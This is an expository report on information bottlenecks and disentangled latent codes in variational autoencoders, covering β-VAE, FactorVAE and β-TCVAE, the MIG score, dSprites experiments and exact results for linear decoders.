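# Information bottlenecks and disentangled latent factors: why a limit on information can separate them, and what the decoding function changes

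## What are latent codes, information bottlenecks and disentangled factors?

A latent code is a short vector of numbers that holds everything a machine-learning model keeps about an input. The model's encoder turns the input into the code, and its decoder turns the code back into data. When the code is noisy and the training objective penalizes the information in it, the code carries only part of what is in the input. Researchers call this limit an information bottleneck. Some models of this kind, trained on pictures without labels, learn a code in which each underlying property of the picture, such as an object's position or size, has its own coordinate. These properties are the factors of the data, and a code that separates them in this way is disentangled.

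Separate coordinates are useful because a simple function can then use one property and ignore the rest. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, pointed out that a shape classifier would still work when colour and size take new values. They obtained such codes by penalising information more heavily, and conjectured that the heavier penalty caused the separation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, objected that the reason for the effect was still not explicit.

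The running example is a set of black images of 64 by 64 pixels, each with one white shape that varies in horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation. An image has 4,096 pixel values, but anyone who knows the outline of the shape needs only four numbers to redraw the image. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a test set of such images. It has 737,280 images, one for each combination of 3 shapes (square, ellipse and heart), 6 sizes, 40 rotations, and 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions.

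### The encoder, the noise and the decoder

Most of the work on this question builds on the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. For each image x, the encoder, a neural network, puts out two numbers per coordinate of the code: a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The code itself is a random draw,

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ εⱼ,

where εⱼ is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. An image therefore has a whole cloud of possible codes, and this cloud is the posterior, q(z|x). The noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in the others, so the cloud can be long in one coordinate and short in another but cannot lie at a slant. Such a posterior is diagonal. Kingma and Welling adopted the diagonal form as a modelling assumption and noted that many other forms were possible. Writing the noise as a separate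 input has a practical purpose: the code becomes an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ, so gradient descent can adjust the encoder in spite of the random draw.

The decoder takes the sampled code and returns a probability distribution over images, p(x|z). For black-and-white images, it can return, for each pixel, the probability that it is white. Training favours encoders and decoders that together give the original image a high log-probability. If the noise in the coordinate for horizontal position amounts to three pixels, no decoder can place the edge of the shape exactly. The best output is then a blur, which lowers the log-probability of the original image.

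Less noise gives a sharper picture, and the prior determines the penalty for reducing the noise. The prior, p(z), is a fixed distribution over codes, the same for every image and usually a standard Gaussian in each coordinate. If the encoder's posterior equals the prior for every image, the code is pure noise and contains no information about the image.

### What a code costs

The cost of the code for one image is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from posterior to prior: the average of ln q(z|x) − ln p(z) over codes drawn from the posterior. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For a diagonal Gaussian posterior and a standard Gaussian prior it has a closed form, which Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive step by step:

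KL = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ² ).

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a KL divergence of zero from the standard normal prior. With μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 2.93 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Halving σ to 0.05 raises it to 3.62 nats. The increase is almost exactly ln 2 nats, or one bit, because the position is specified twice as precisely. Without the μⱼ² term, the encoder could keep σ = 1 and transmit any amount of information by spreading the means far enough apart, and the remaining terms would still add up to zero.

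The average of this cost over all images is the rate. It is closely related to the mutual information I(X;Z), the amount that the code reveals about the image. Let q(z) be the average posterior, the distribution of codes over the whole data set. Mutual information is the average of ln q(z|x) − ln q(z), so adding and subtracting ln q(z) inside the KL divergence gives

ln q(z|x) − ln p(z) = ( ln q(z|x) − ln q(z) ) + ( ln q(z) − ln p(z) ),

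and averaging both sides gives

rate = I(X;Z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ).

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO Surgery*, drew attention to this split and observed that the prior enters only through the last term. That term cannot be negative, so the rate is an upper bound on the information. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) describes the term as the gap in this bound, and the gap is zero when the average posterior matches the prior. For example, if one coordinate has σ = 0.1 and its means follow a Gaussian over the data set with mean 0 and variance 0.99, the codes as a whole follow the standard Gaussian, and rate and information both equal 2.30 nats. If the encoder adds 2 to every mean, the information stays the same but the rate rises to 4.30 nats.

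In practice the gap can be large. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, gradually raised the rate of a model trained on the dSprites images and reported good reconstructions of all the factors at 23.8 nats. The dataset has 737,280 equally likely images, so a code can carry at most ln 737,280, or 13.5 nats, of information about which image it represents. More than 10 nats of the rate must therefore have come from the mismatch between the average posterior and the prior. Chen and colleagues split this mismatch into further terms. One of them, the total correlation, measures how far the coordinates are from being statistically independent.

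### Three objectives

The bottleneck idea is older than the variational autoencoder. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted to define which information in a signal is relevant. Their example was speech. A transcript needs far less information than the sound wave, so one can compress the wave a great deal and lose none of the words, provided one has said in advance that the words are what matters. They therefore brought in a second variable Y, here the transcript, and looked for a code Z of the signal X that minimises

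I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y).

Most later papers multiply the other term by β and maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X). The rest of this report uses that convention, in which a large β means strong compression.

Mutual information is hard to compute. For years the method was practical only for discrete variables with few states or for variables that are jointly Gaussian. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made it usable with neural networks by replacing both terms with bounds. A trained decoder p(y|z) stands in for the true distribution of the target given the code. Since no stand-in can beat the true distribution on average, the decoder's mean log-probability plus the entropy of Y is a lower bound on I(Z;Y). For I(Z;X) they used the rate, an upper bound. The entropy of Y is a constant, so what remains is to minimise

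E[ −ln p(y|z) ] + β E[ KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) ],

where E is the average over data and noise.

In their experiments on features of photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand object classes, a classifier with this bottleneck reached 80.12% accuracy using about 45 bits per image, compared with 78.75% for the same network without a stochastic code. On handwritten digits, the error rose sharply once β passed roughly 0.01. At that value the code held less than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is too little to distinguish ten digits.

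Higgins and colleagues arrived at their objective from another side. They asked for the highest average log-probability of the images subject to a ceiling on the KL divergence, and turned the ceiling into a price by the method of Lagrange multipliers. The result, the β-VAE, maximises

E[ ln p(x|z) ] − β E[ KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) ].

With β = 1 this is the variational autoencoder of Kingma and Welling. Higgins and colleagues postulated that disentangling needs β > 1. The relation between the β-VAE and the variational bottleneck takes two lines:

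Bottleneck with target y: minimise E[ −ln p(y|z) ] + β E[ KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) ].

When y = x, the objective is to minimise E[ −ln p(x|z) ] + β E[ KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) ], which is the β-VAE objective with its sign reversed.

This substitution causes a problem. When the target is the input itself, I(Z;Y) equals I(Z;X), so the exact bottleneck objective reduces to (1 − β) I(Z;X). More information is then always better if β is below 1, while the best code carries no information about the input if β is above 1. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* describes a more general problem, which is that varying β doesn't trace out the trade-off between compression and prediction whenever the target is a deterministic function of the input. In their derivation of the β-VAE, Alemi and colleagues penalize information about the index of the training image instead of the image, but the two are equivalent if all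 the training images differ.

So why does a β-VAE with a price above 1 learn anything? The answer lies in the bounds. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, write R for the rate, D for the distortion (the average of −ln p(x|z)) and H for the entropy of the data, and show that

H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R.

It follows that D + βR is at least H + (β − 1)R. If the decoder could represent any distribution, then for β > 1 the minimum would be at R = 0, where the decoder produces the right mixture of images without using the code. This is an extreme case of posterior collapse, the state in which a coordinate or the whole code carries no information. An ordinary decoder cannot produce that mixture without the code. If it treats the pixels as independent given the code, it can draw a coherent white square in the right place only if the code carries the square's position. Encoding the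 position adds a few nats to R but removes many more from D. When β is above 1, a useful code can therefore minimize D + βR only because the decoder is limited.

### Disentangled, or merely recoverable

There is no single agreed definition of a disentangled code. Most papers on the β-VAE use a version of one that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave in 2013. As Kim and Mnih put it in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), a change in one coordinate should correspond to a change in exactly one factor. For the white shape, changing one coordinate should move the shape sideways without changing its vertical position, size or rotation. Kim and Mnih call the definition simplistic because it doesn't allow for factors that are correlated or form a hierarchy, and they think it suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

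A much weaker property is that some function can recover each factor from the code. The raw image has this property, because one can measure the position of the shape from the pixels, and nobody would call the pixels disentangled. A subtler case starts from a good code with horizontal position h and vertical position v, and turns it by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (h + v)/√2, z₂ = (h − v)/√2.

No information is lost, since h can be recovered as (z₁ + z₂)/√2, but each coordinate now moves the shape along a diagonal. Statistical independence does not distinguish the two codes either, because if h and v are independent standard Gaussians, so are z₁ and z₂. Higgins and colleagues gave the same warning about principal component analysis and independent component analysis, two classical methods whose independent coordinates generally do not line up with the factors. The diagonals describe position just as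 well as the horizontal and the vertical do, so a code is disentangled only relative to a list of factors. On the test sets, that list comes from whoever wrote the program that drew the images.

### Scoring a code

The score that Higgins and colleagues proposed uses pairs of images that share the value of one factor and differ at random in the others. A linear classifier has to identify the shared factor from the absolute difference between the two codes, averaged over many such pairs. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100% on dSprites, with shape excluded, although its code captured only the two positions and the size, not rotation. The classifier could infer that rotation was the shared factor when none of the other three factors was constant.

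The mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen and colleagues needs no classifier. For each factor vₖ one computes the information that every coordinate carries about it, takes the best coordinate and the second best, and divides the difference by the entropy H(vₖ), so that factors with many values do not dominate. The score is the average over the K factors:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ ( I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ) ) / H(vₖ).

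It lies between 0 and 1. In a small example that can be worked by hand, the shape is small or large (s = 0 or 1) and stands on the left or right (h = 0 or 1). All four images are equally likely, and there is no noise. Each factor then has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

| Code | Information about size, by coordinate (nats) | Information about position, by coordinate (nats) | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
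| Separate: z₁ = s, z₂ = h | 0.69, 0 | 0, 0.69 | 1 |
| Mixed: z₁ = s + h, z₂ = s − h | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0 |
| Copied: z₁ = s, z₂ = h, z₃ = s | 0.69, 0, 0.69 | 0, 0.69, 0 | 0.5 |
| Packed: z₁ = 2s + h, z₂ = 0 | 0.69, 0 | 0.69, 0 | 1 |

The mixed code scores 0 even though (z₁ + z₂)/2 returns the size without error, so MIG separates disentangled codes from codes that merely allow recovery. It also penalises redundancy, as the copied code shows. Chen and colleagues intended both effects. The packed code gets a perfect score even though its first coordinate takes four values and determines both factors, which violates the definition of disentangled. This happens because MIG checks whether each factor has one clearly best coordinate, but not whether two factors share it. A high MIG is therefore good evidence that the factors are not spread over several coordinates, but weaker evidence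 that each coordinate responds to only one factor.

All such scores require data whose factors are known, which is why much of the evidence comes from a few artificial datasets. Besides dSprites, these include Shapes3D (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*), which has 480,000 images of three-dimensional scenes that vary in six factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation. MPI3D, from 2019, consists of photographs and computer renderings of a robot arm holding an object.

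### Decoder, editing function and probe

Three different functions take a code as input, and researchers describe all of them as simple or complex, so it is important to know which one they mean.

The encoder and decoder learn together, so the decoder's limits help determine what the encoder puts into the code. On images of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues compared a plain decoder, which produces the image from the code, with the more powerful PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the earlier pixels as well as the code. Their toy problem, in which the true hidden variable shared 0.5 nats with the observations, shows how much a powerful decoder can change what the code contains. A very flexible model trained at β = 1 reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly with a rate of 0.0002 nats, so its code was effectively empty. When they trained the same model to hold its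 rate at 0.5 nats, the code fell into two clusters that matched the two true classes.

An editing function takes a code for a change and an additional input, which is either the object to be changed or an embedding of it (a vector that a network has computed from the object), and returns the changed object. In the running example, the object is one image of a white square, and the code might stand for a shift of four pixels to the right. A simple editing function adds the code to the embedding, while a complex one may feed both through a deep network and apply the same code differently to different objects. Because the function receives the original, the code has to carry only the difference. An editing function trained jointly with the encoder of the change takes the decoder's place in the objective and can shape the code as the decoder does, but one added after the code has been learned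 can't influence it.

Researchers train a probe to read off a factor after the code is fixed, so the probe's complexity has no effect on the code but a large effect on what they conclude about it. A linear probe recovers size perfectly from the mixed code in the table above, and a deep network could recover it from raw pixels. Higgins and colleagues chose a low-capacity linear classifier for their score because they did not want the classifier itself to do the disentangling. A successful probe shows that the code contains usable information about the factor, meaning information that functions of the probe's class can recover. It does not show whether the factor has a coordinate of its own.

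## Why would a price on information separate the factors?

In 2018, Burgess and colleagues proposed that noise in the code causes images to be arranged smoothly within it, and that coordinates align with factors because a nat used to encode one factor improves the picture more than a nat used to encode another. Other researchers argued the same year that the extra penalty on information only does harm, and that a penalty on dependence between coordinates separates the factors.

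### Noise makes neighbours

Burgess and colleagues treat each coordinate of the code as a separate noisy channel. To transmit more, the encoder must move the posterior means for different images apart or reduce the noise, and both raise the rate. A large penalty on the rate therefore pushes the posteriors for different images together until they overlap.

Suppose one coordinate encodes the horizontal position of the white shape, and the posterior for each of the 32 positions overlaps with its neighbors. Some codes drawn for position 10 will then be more typical of position 11. If the positions lie in order along the coordinate, the resulting error is a shift of one step, and most pixels are still right. Shuffling the 32 means so that position 10 lies next to position 27 doesn't change the rate, because the same means and standard deviations are only assigned to different images. But each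 such error now puts the shape in the wrong part of the picture. An ordered code therefore gives better reconstructions at the same rate, and order matters more as the overlap grows.

Burgess and colleagues compared two models on images of a blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The model with β = 1 spread the two factors over four coordinates. A small step in the code usually moved the spot a little, but at some points the spot jumped, and images decoded near these jumps were poor or contained two spots. The model with β = 150 used two coordinates, and small steps in them moved the spot a little. The comparison included no values between 1 and 150, so it does not show how large β has to be.

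Locality cannot choose the axes, as Burgess and colleagues acknowledge. A map of positions turned by 45 degrees has exactly the same neighbours.

### Where the first nats go

If a decoder puts the shape a few pixels off, the log-probability of the image drops steeply, while a small error in size changes only the pixels at the shape's edge. When the limit on information is very tight, the best code therefore describes only position. Each further gain in the precision of position improves the image less, until a rough indication of size improves it more.

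For example, suppose position and size are independent standard Gaussians, and an error e lowers the log-probability by 50e² in position but by 2e² in size. A coordinate with noise σ, scaled so that its codes as a whole follow the prior, uses −ln σ nats and lets the decoder recover its factor with a mean squared error of σ². The marginal gain in log-probability per nat is then 100σ² for position and 4σ² for size. Both coordinates start as pure noise (σ = 1), so all capacity first goes to position, where the gain is larger. After ln 5, or 1.61 nats, σ for position has fallen to 0.2 and the gain there has dropped to 4 per nat, the same as for size, so both receive capacity from then on. At 3.00 nats in total, position has σ = 0.1, size has σ = 0.5, and the marginal gain is 1 per nat in both. A β-VAE with β = 1 would stop there, and one with β = 4 would stop just before size entered the code.

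Burgess and colleagues measured this order on dSprites with a simplified model. In place of an encoder that sees the image, they took the true factors, multiplied each by a learned scale and added learned noise. A decoder then had to redraw the image from these noisy factors. To control the rate they maximised

E[ ln p(x|z) ] − w · | rate − C |,

where w is a large weight and C a target, which they raised from 0.5 to 25 nats in the course of training. Below 5 nats only the two position channels carried any information, in equal shares, and the reconstructions were blurs in the right place. The size channel opened at about 6 nats. Naming one of the 1,024 positions exactly takes ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, so size entered the code before position was exact, as the argument from diminishing returns predicts. By 7.3 nats the reconstructions had the right size, by 15.4 the right shape, and by 23.8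 the right rotation.

However, the experimenters supplied the true factors and gave each one its own channel from the start. The result shows the order in which a model allocates its capacity, but it cannot show that a model trained on images alone would learn these axes.

### Unequal precision needs separate coordinates

The diagonal posterior provides the link between precision and axes, because its noise cloud cannot lie at a slant.

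In the example above, suppose the encoder uses the mixed coordinates (position + size)/√2 and (position − size)/√2. The decoder has to combine both to recover either factor, so the error variance of each factor is the average of the two noise variances. Position and size are therefore equally precise, whatever noise levels the encoder sets. Reducing the error in position to 0.1 also reduces the error in size to 0.1, which takes 2 ln 10, or 4.61 nats, compared with 3.00 for the separate code. The additional 1.61 nats go into precision about size that hardly improves the picture. With only 3.00 nats, the mixed code would have an error of 0.22 in position instead of 0.1. This preference for particular axes is a theorem when the decoder is linear.

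Without the diagonal restriction the advantage disappears. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, considered Gaussian posteriors of any orientation with a prior that is equally wide in all directions. They proved that one can rotate the code, and the decoder with it, without changing the β-VAE objective at all. They also showed what the price does on its own. Apart from a rescaling of the code, raising β above 1 is equivalent to adding a reward of

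½ (β − 1) ln |S|

to the ordinary objective, where S is the covariance matrix of the posterior. The determinant |S| measures the volume of the noise cloud, and a rotation leaves volume unchanged. The price thus controls how much the posteriors overlap, and any preference for axes has to come from the restriction on their form.

The experiments of Mathieu and colleagues on dSprites are less favourable to the argument. They used the score that Kim and Mnih had proposed to replace that of Higgins and colleagues. It is computed by holding one factor fixed, varying the others, and checking whether the coordinate that varies least identifies the fixed factor. Raising β did not improve this score with the standard prior, but giving the prior's coordinates unequal variances did. The scores differed greatly between training runs, and the estimates are based on 100 networks.

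The argument gives no reason to separate two factors that need the same precision. If position and size both needed σ = 0.1, the separate and mixed codes would each require 4.61 nats. Horizontal and vertical position are such a pair, since they shared the capacity equally in the dSprites experiment. Yet models trained on images often give them separate coordinates. One possible reason is that the two positions need equal precision only on average, and not in each image. The positions fill the frame evenly while the prior is bell-shaped, so an encoder that matches the prior has to stretch the scale near the edges. For a shape halfway up the frame and 5% of the width from the left edge, a one-pixel error is then almost four times as large in the horizontal coordinate as in the vertical one. A diagonal posterior can match that difference only if its axes are horizontal and vertical.

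*A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (Sikka, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) points out a different difficulty, which is that a diagonal posterior treats the factors as independent given the image, even though factors that are independent across the data set may not be. For example, if only the left edge of the white shape is visible, a larger shape must have its centre further to the right, so size and position become dependent. In a linear model with two factors and 128 outputs, Sikka and colleagues found that the encoder's posterior was closest to the true one at an intermediate β. A nonlinear model trained on mixtures of ten digit images behaved the same way. They also proved that if the decoder is fixed, β = 1 gives the posterior closest to the one the decoder implies. In their account, therefore, a higher β can help recover the factors only if the decoder adapts to it.

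### Raising the capacity gradually

Under a fixed high penalty on information, the model never encodes the factors that improve the picture least. Burgess and colleagues therefore applied the rising target C to an ordinary encoder that sees only images. For dSprites, they set w to 1,000 and raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps; for photographs of faces, they raised it to 50 nats. The idea is that the model settles on coordinates for position while nothing else is worth encoding, then uses the remaining coordinates for later factors.

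On a coloured version of dSprites, the trained model had separate coordinates for vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three more for colour, and two that carried no information. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals. Burgess and colleagues judged the separation by changing one coordinate at a time and looking at the decoded images. They did not use a numerical score, so the evidence is weaker than the clear separation suggests.

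Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018), in *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, tried the schedule on images of two balls of different sizes, again without supplying the factors. The model encoded the larger ball first, as the argument predicts, because misplacing that ball makes more pixels wrong. In most cases it also separated the positions of the two balls. The comparison model had a price of 1 and no rising target, so the experiment does not show whether the schedule or the higher price made the difference.

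Laversanne-Finot and colleagues then used the code to set goals for a simulated robot arm. Coordinates that belonged to the same ball had similar KL divergences, so the researchers used that value to group the coordinates into pairs. With these pairs as goals, the arm explored as widely as it did when given the true positions. The test confirms that the model had separated the balls. It gives little evidence about whether the model had also separated horizontal from vertical position, because a pair would have worked equally well if both its coordinates mixed the two.

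Later schedules control the same quantity in other ways. *β-Annealed Variational Autoencoder for glitches* (2021) lowers β linearly from a high value to 1, which removes the need to choose a final capacity and ends with ordinary VAE training. *Unsupervised learning of acquisition variability in structural connectomes* (2026), a study of maps of the brain's wiring, places the limit inside the encoder by multiplying both μ and ln σ² by a number λ that rises from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, every posterior equals the prior regardless of the network's raw outputs. With only a penalty in the objective, those outputs can drift to extreme values early in training.

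*Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement* (2024) finds a similar effect in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. The amount of information that matters differs from step to step, so different factors could be learned at different noise levels. The paper proposes this as one reason its model separates factors, along with the model's cross-attention.

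### The three parts of the rate

The rival explanation starts from a finer accounting of the rate. If the coordinates of the prior are independent, the mismatch between the average posterior q(z) and the prior splits into two parts. Chen and colleagues add and subtract the logarithm of the product of the single-coordinate distributions q(zⱼ), which gives

rate = I(X;Z) + KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ).

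The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent over the whole data set. The last sum measures how far each coordinate, taken alone, departs from its prior.

The total correlation term penalizes a code that stores the same factor twice. If position is again a standard Gaussian, one coordinate with σ = 0.1 uses 2.30 nats to recover it with a mean squared error of 0.01. Two coordinates that both carry position, each with its own noise, reach the same error with σ = 0.141. Each uses 1.96 nats, for a total of 3.92. Together they carry no more information about position than the single coordinate did, so the mutual information is still 2.30 nats. Each coordinate on its own follows the prior, so the last sum is zero. The remaining 1.62 nats are total correlation. At β = 4, the duplicate would lower the objective by 6.5 without improving the reconstruction.

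A factor can also be split across two coordinates without duplication. One coordinate could encode whether the shape is in the left or right half of the frame, and the other its position within that half. If all positions are equally likely, the two coordinates are independent, so the total correlation is zero even though they encode one factor. The noise argument does count against this code, because neighbouring positions on either side of the middle get very different codes, as at the breaks in the blurred-spot model at β = 1.

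### The case against charging for information

Kim and Mnih objected that a β-VAE multiplies every part of the rate by β, although only some parts encourage independence. Penalizing the mutual information more heavily removes information about the image from the code. The reconstructions get worse, and at high β the code may no longer contain enough information to recover the factors. Their alternative, FactorVAE, keeps the rate at a weight of 1 and adds a penalty of γ times the total correlation. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues has an equivalent objective, in which β multiplies only the total correlation.

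| Model | Weight on information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on per-coordinate terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |

The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is difficult because q(z) is a mixture with one component for every image. Kim and Mnih train a classifier to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, in which each coordinate comes from a different image. The classifier can tell them apart only if the coordinates are dependent, and its confidence gives the estimate. The estimate was consistently too low, but the true total correlation still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ. Chen and colleagues instead estimate q(z) from each batch of images with a weighted formula, which requires no second network.

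On dSprites, FactorVAE reached a mean score of 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's measure, compared with 0.73 for the β-VAE at about the same reconstruction error. Both models found the two positions and size but had trouble with rotation and shape. On 3D Shapes, their best mean scores were similar, but FactorVAE reconstructed the images better. Chen and colleagues obtained a better balance between MIG and the fit to the data with β-TCVAE than with the β-VAE. On images of chairs, β-TCVAE also found two properties that the β-VAE missed, the material and the rotation of swivel legs. Chen and colleagues suggest that these subtle properties need more information in the code than a β-VAE allows. However, β-TCVAE is far from reliable, as about half of its runs could still score poorly.

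So an extra penalty on information is an inefficient way to get separate factors. The ordinary penalty may still help, but FactorVAE cannot test this because it keeps the penalty's weight at 1. To justify keeping it, Kim and Mnih cite earlier work on an autoencoder without the information term, where adding noise to the encoder's input was found to be crucial. This suggests that some limit on information is essential. But Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on mutual information from their objective and saw no significant difference in performance. The encoder in that test still added independent noise to each coordinate, although the objective no longer penalized reducing the noise in the same way. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls the role of the information term controversial.

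### Which part chooses the axes

Chen and colleagues attribute the β-VAE's success to the total correlation. This is plausible for duplicates, but it cannot explain why the coordinates line up with the factors. For example, horizontal and vertical position could each be spread evenly over the frame and encoded with the same very small noise. If each has its own coordinate, the total correlation is 0, and the per-coordinate terms add up to 0.353 nats because a flat distribution differs from the bell-shaped prior. Turning the code by 45 degrees makes the coordinates dependent and raises the total correlation to 0.307 nats. It also makes each coordinate's distribution more bell-shaped, which lowers the sum of the per-coordinate terms to 0.046 nats. The total is still 0.353 nats. A β-VAE multiplies both parts by the same β, so its penalty is the same for both codes, in agreement with the theorem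 of Mathieu and colleagues.

FactorVAE does penalize the turned code, by an additional 12.3 when γ = 40, the value that gave its best score on dSprites. The two explanations therefore apply to different models. In a β-VAE, the axes must come from unequal noise and the diagonal posterior, as Burgess and colleagues argue. A separate penalty on total correlation can also pick out factors of equal importance, provided that their distributions are not Gaussian. A flexible encoder can still avoid this penalty by first making each position Gaussian and then turning the code, which brings the total correlation back to zero. A general form of this construction underlies a theorem that unsupervised disentangling is impossible without further assumptions.

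Kim and Mnih call a low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. If all coordinates but one collapse to the prior, the total correlation is zero but the code is still not disentangled. Chen and colleagues found a strongly negative relation between total correlation and MIG across β-TCVAE models, averaged over 40 random starts, but a weaker one across β-VAEs. Factors in real data are also often dependent, in which case a penalty on dependence penalizes the correct description. When Chen and colleagues sampled face images so that the two pose angles were dependent, their method could still separate the angles, but was less likely to.

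Training penalises the noisy sampled codes, but most users take the mean μ and discard the noise. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports that stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised that of the means. A follow-up over more data sets, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), makes the more cautious claim that the total correlation of the means does not necessarily fall.

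Sampled codes can be almost independent even when their means are perfectly dependent. Suppose one coordinate carries position with σ = 0.1, and another has a mean of 0.01 times the position and σ = 1. Noise hides nearly all of the second coordinate's dependence on position, so the sampled codes have a total correlation of about 0.00005 nats. The means determine each other exactly, so their total correlation is infinite. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives a bound on the total correlation of sampled codes that holds for any distribution of the means, and identifies this as the cause of the disparity between the two total correlations.

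Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) combine the two approaches in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, training with a capacity target and a total-correlation penalty in one objective. They say the target mainly controls how much information passes, and the penalty controls how the code arranges it. Across seven image and tabular datasets, they report a better overall balance between separation and reconstruction than with the older models. They also suggest that a tight limit suits images better than tables. Neighbouring pixels share much of their information, so a model can discard a lot and still reconstruct the picture, whereas the columns of a table overlap less, so the same limit would remove information that no other column supplies.

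## What can be proved when the decoder is linear?

With a linear decoder and Gaussian noise, the β-VAE has an exact solution, which is a form of principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which data vary most. The code drops any direction whose variance falls below a threshold set by β, the weight on the information penalty. Because the posterior is diagonal, each remaining direction has its own coordinate in the code.

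A linear decoder builds an image by adding fixed pictures, each weighted by a value in the code. It can imitate shifting a white square by about a pixel, by adding a picture that brightens one edge of the square and darkens the opposite edge, but it cannot slide the square across the frame. The results below are exact only for changes that can be made by adding fixed pictures.

### One direction at a time

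Suppose the data have mean zero, and the decoder returns a Gaussian with mean Wz, where W is a matrix, and a fixed noise variance σ² in every pixel. Then −ln p(x|z) equals ‖x − Wz‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and the β-VAE minimises

E‖x − Wz‖² / (2σ²) + β · rate.

Dividing by β does not move the minimum. It gives

E‖x − Wz‖² / (2βσ²) + rate,

which is the loss of an ordinary variational autoencoder whose decoder noise has variance βσ². The price and the noise therefore matter only through their product, τ = βσ². A model with β = 4 and σ² = 1 learns the same code as one with β = 1 and σ² = 4.

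Now take a single direction of the data, with variance λ. The encoder sends x to a Gaussian with mean vx and variance s², and the decoder returns wz. The loss is

( λ(1 − wv)² + w²s² ) / (2τ) + ½ ( v²λ + s² − 1 − ln s² ).

Setting the derivatives with respect to s² and v to zero gives s² = τ/(w² + τ) and v = w/(w² + τ). With these values, the loss depends only on w:

½ ln( (w² + τ)/τ ) + λ / ( 2(w² + τ) ).

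The quantity w² + τ is the variance that the decoder assigns to the data. If λ is larger than τ, the loss is lowest when this variance is correct, so w² = λ − τ. If λ is smaller than τ, the variance is already too large at w = 0, and the best decoder ignores the code. A direction that survives has

noise variance s² = τ/λ, rate = ½ ln(λ/τ), squared error = τ.

The codes as a whole then follow the standard Gaussian prior, because the means have variance 1 − τ/λ and the noise adds τ/λ. The rate therefore equals the information in the code.

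The threshold is another form of the stopping rule from the example of position and size. One more nat about a direction raises the log-probability of the data by the current squared error divided by σ². Before anything is encoded, the error is λ, so the encoder starts to encode the direction only if λ/σ² exceeds β. It then adds precision until the error has fallen to βσ². The earlier example is this model with variances of 100 and 4 and a noise variance of 1.

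For an example with smaller numbers, suppose two directions have variances 4 and 1, and σ² = 0.5. The table gives the precision of the posterior (one divided by its variance) and the rate for two different weights on the rate term.

| Price | βσ² | Variance 4: precision | Variance 4: rate (nats) | Variance 1: precision | Variance 1: rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.04 | 2 | 0.35 |
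| β = 3 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 0.49 | 1 (same as the prior) | 0 |

At β = 1, both directions have the same squared error, 0.5, although the code carries three times as much information about the first. At β = 3, the code carries no information about the second direction.

### Several directions and the missing rotation

With many directions, the same loss leads to probabilistic PCA, a model that Tipping and Bishop introduced in 1999. It assumes that each data point is Wz plus noise of variance τ, with z drawn from a standard Gaussian. The best W for a fixed τ is

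W = U (Λ − τI)^½ R,

where the columns of U are the principal directions whose variance exceeds τ, Λ holds those variances, I is the identity matrix, and R is any rotation of the code. The rotation is arbitrary because the model's distribution of data depends on W only through WWᵀ, from which R cancels. Probabilistic PCA therefore finds the space that the principal directions span, but it does not say which coordinate should carry which direction.

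In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved that a diagonal posterior removes this freedom in the linear model with β = 1. If the variances all differ, each column of the decoder matrix at the best solution is a scaled principal direction, and only the order and signs of the coordinates remain free. Dividing by β, as above, extends the result to other values of β when the noise is fixed. They also trained linear models of different sizes on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and the final value of the objective was practically indistinguishable from the maximum likelihood of probabilistic PCA.

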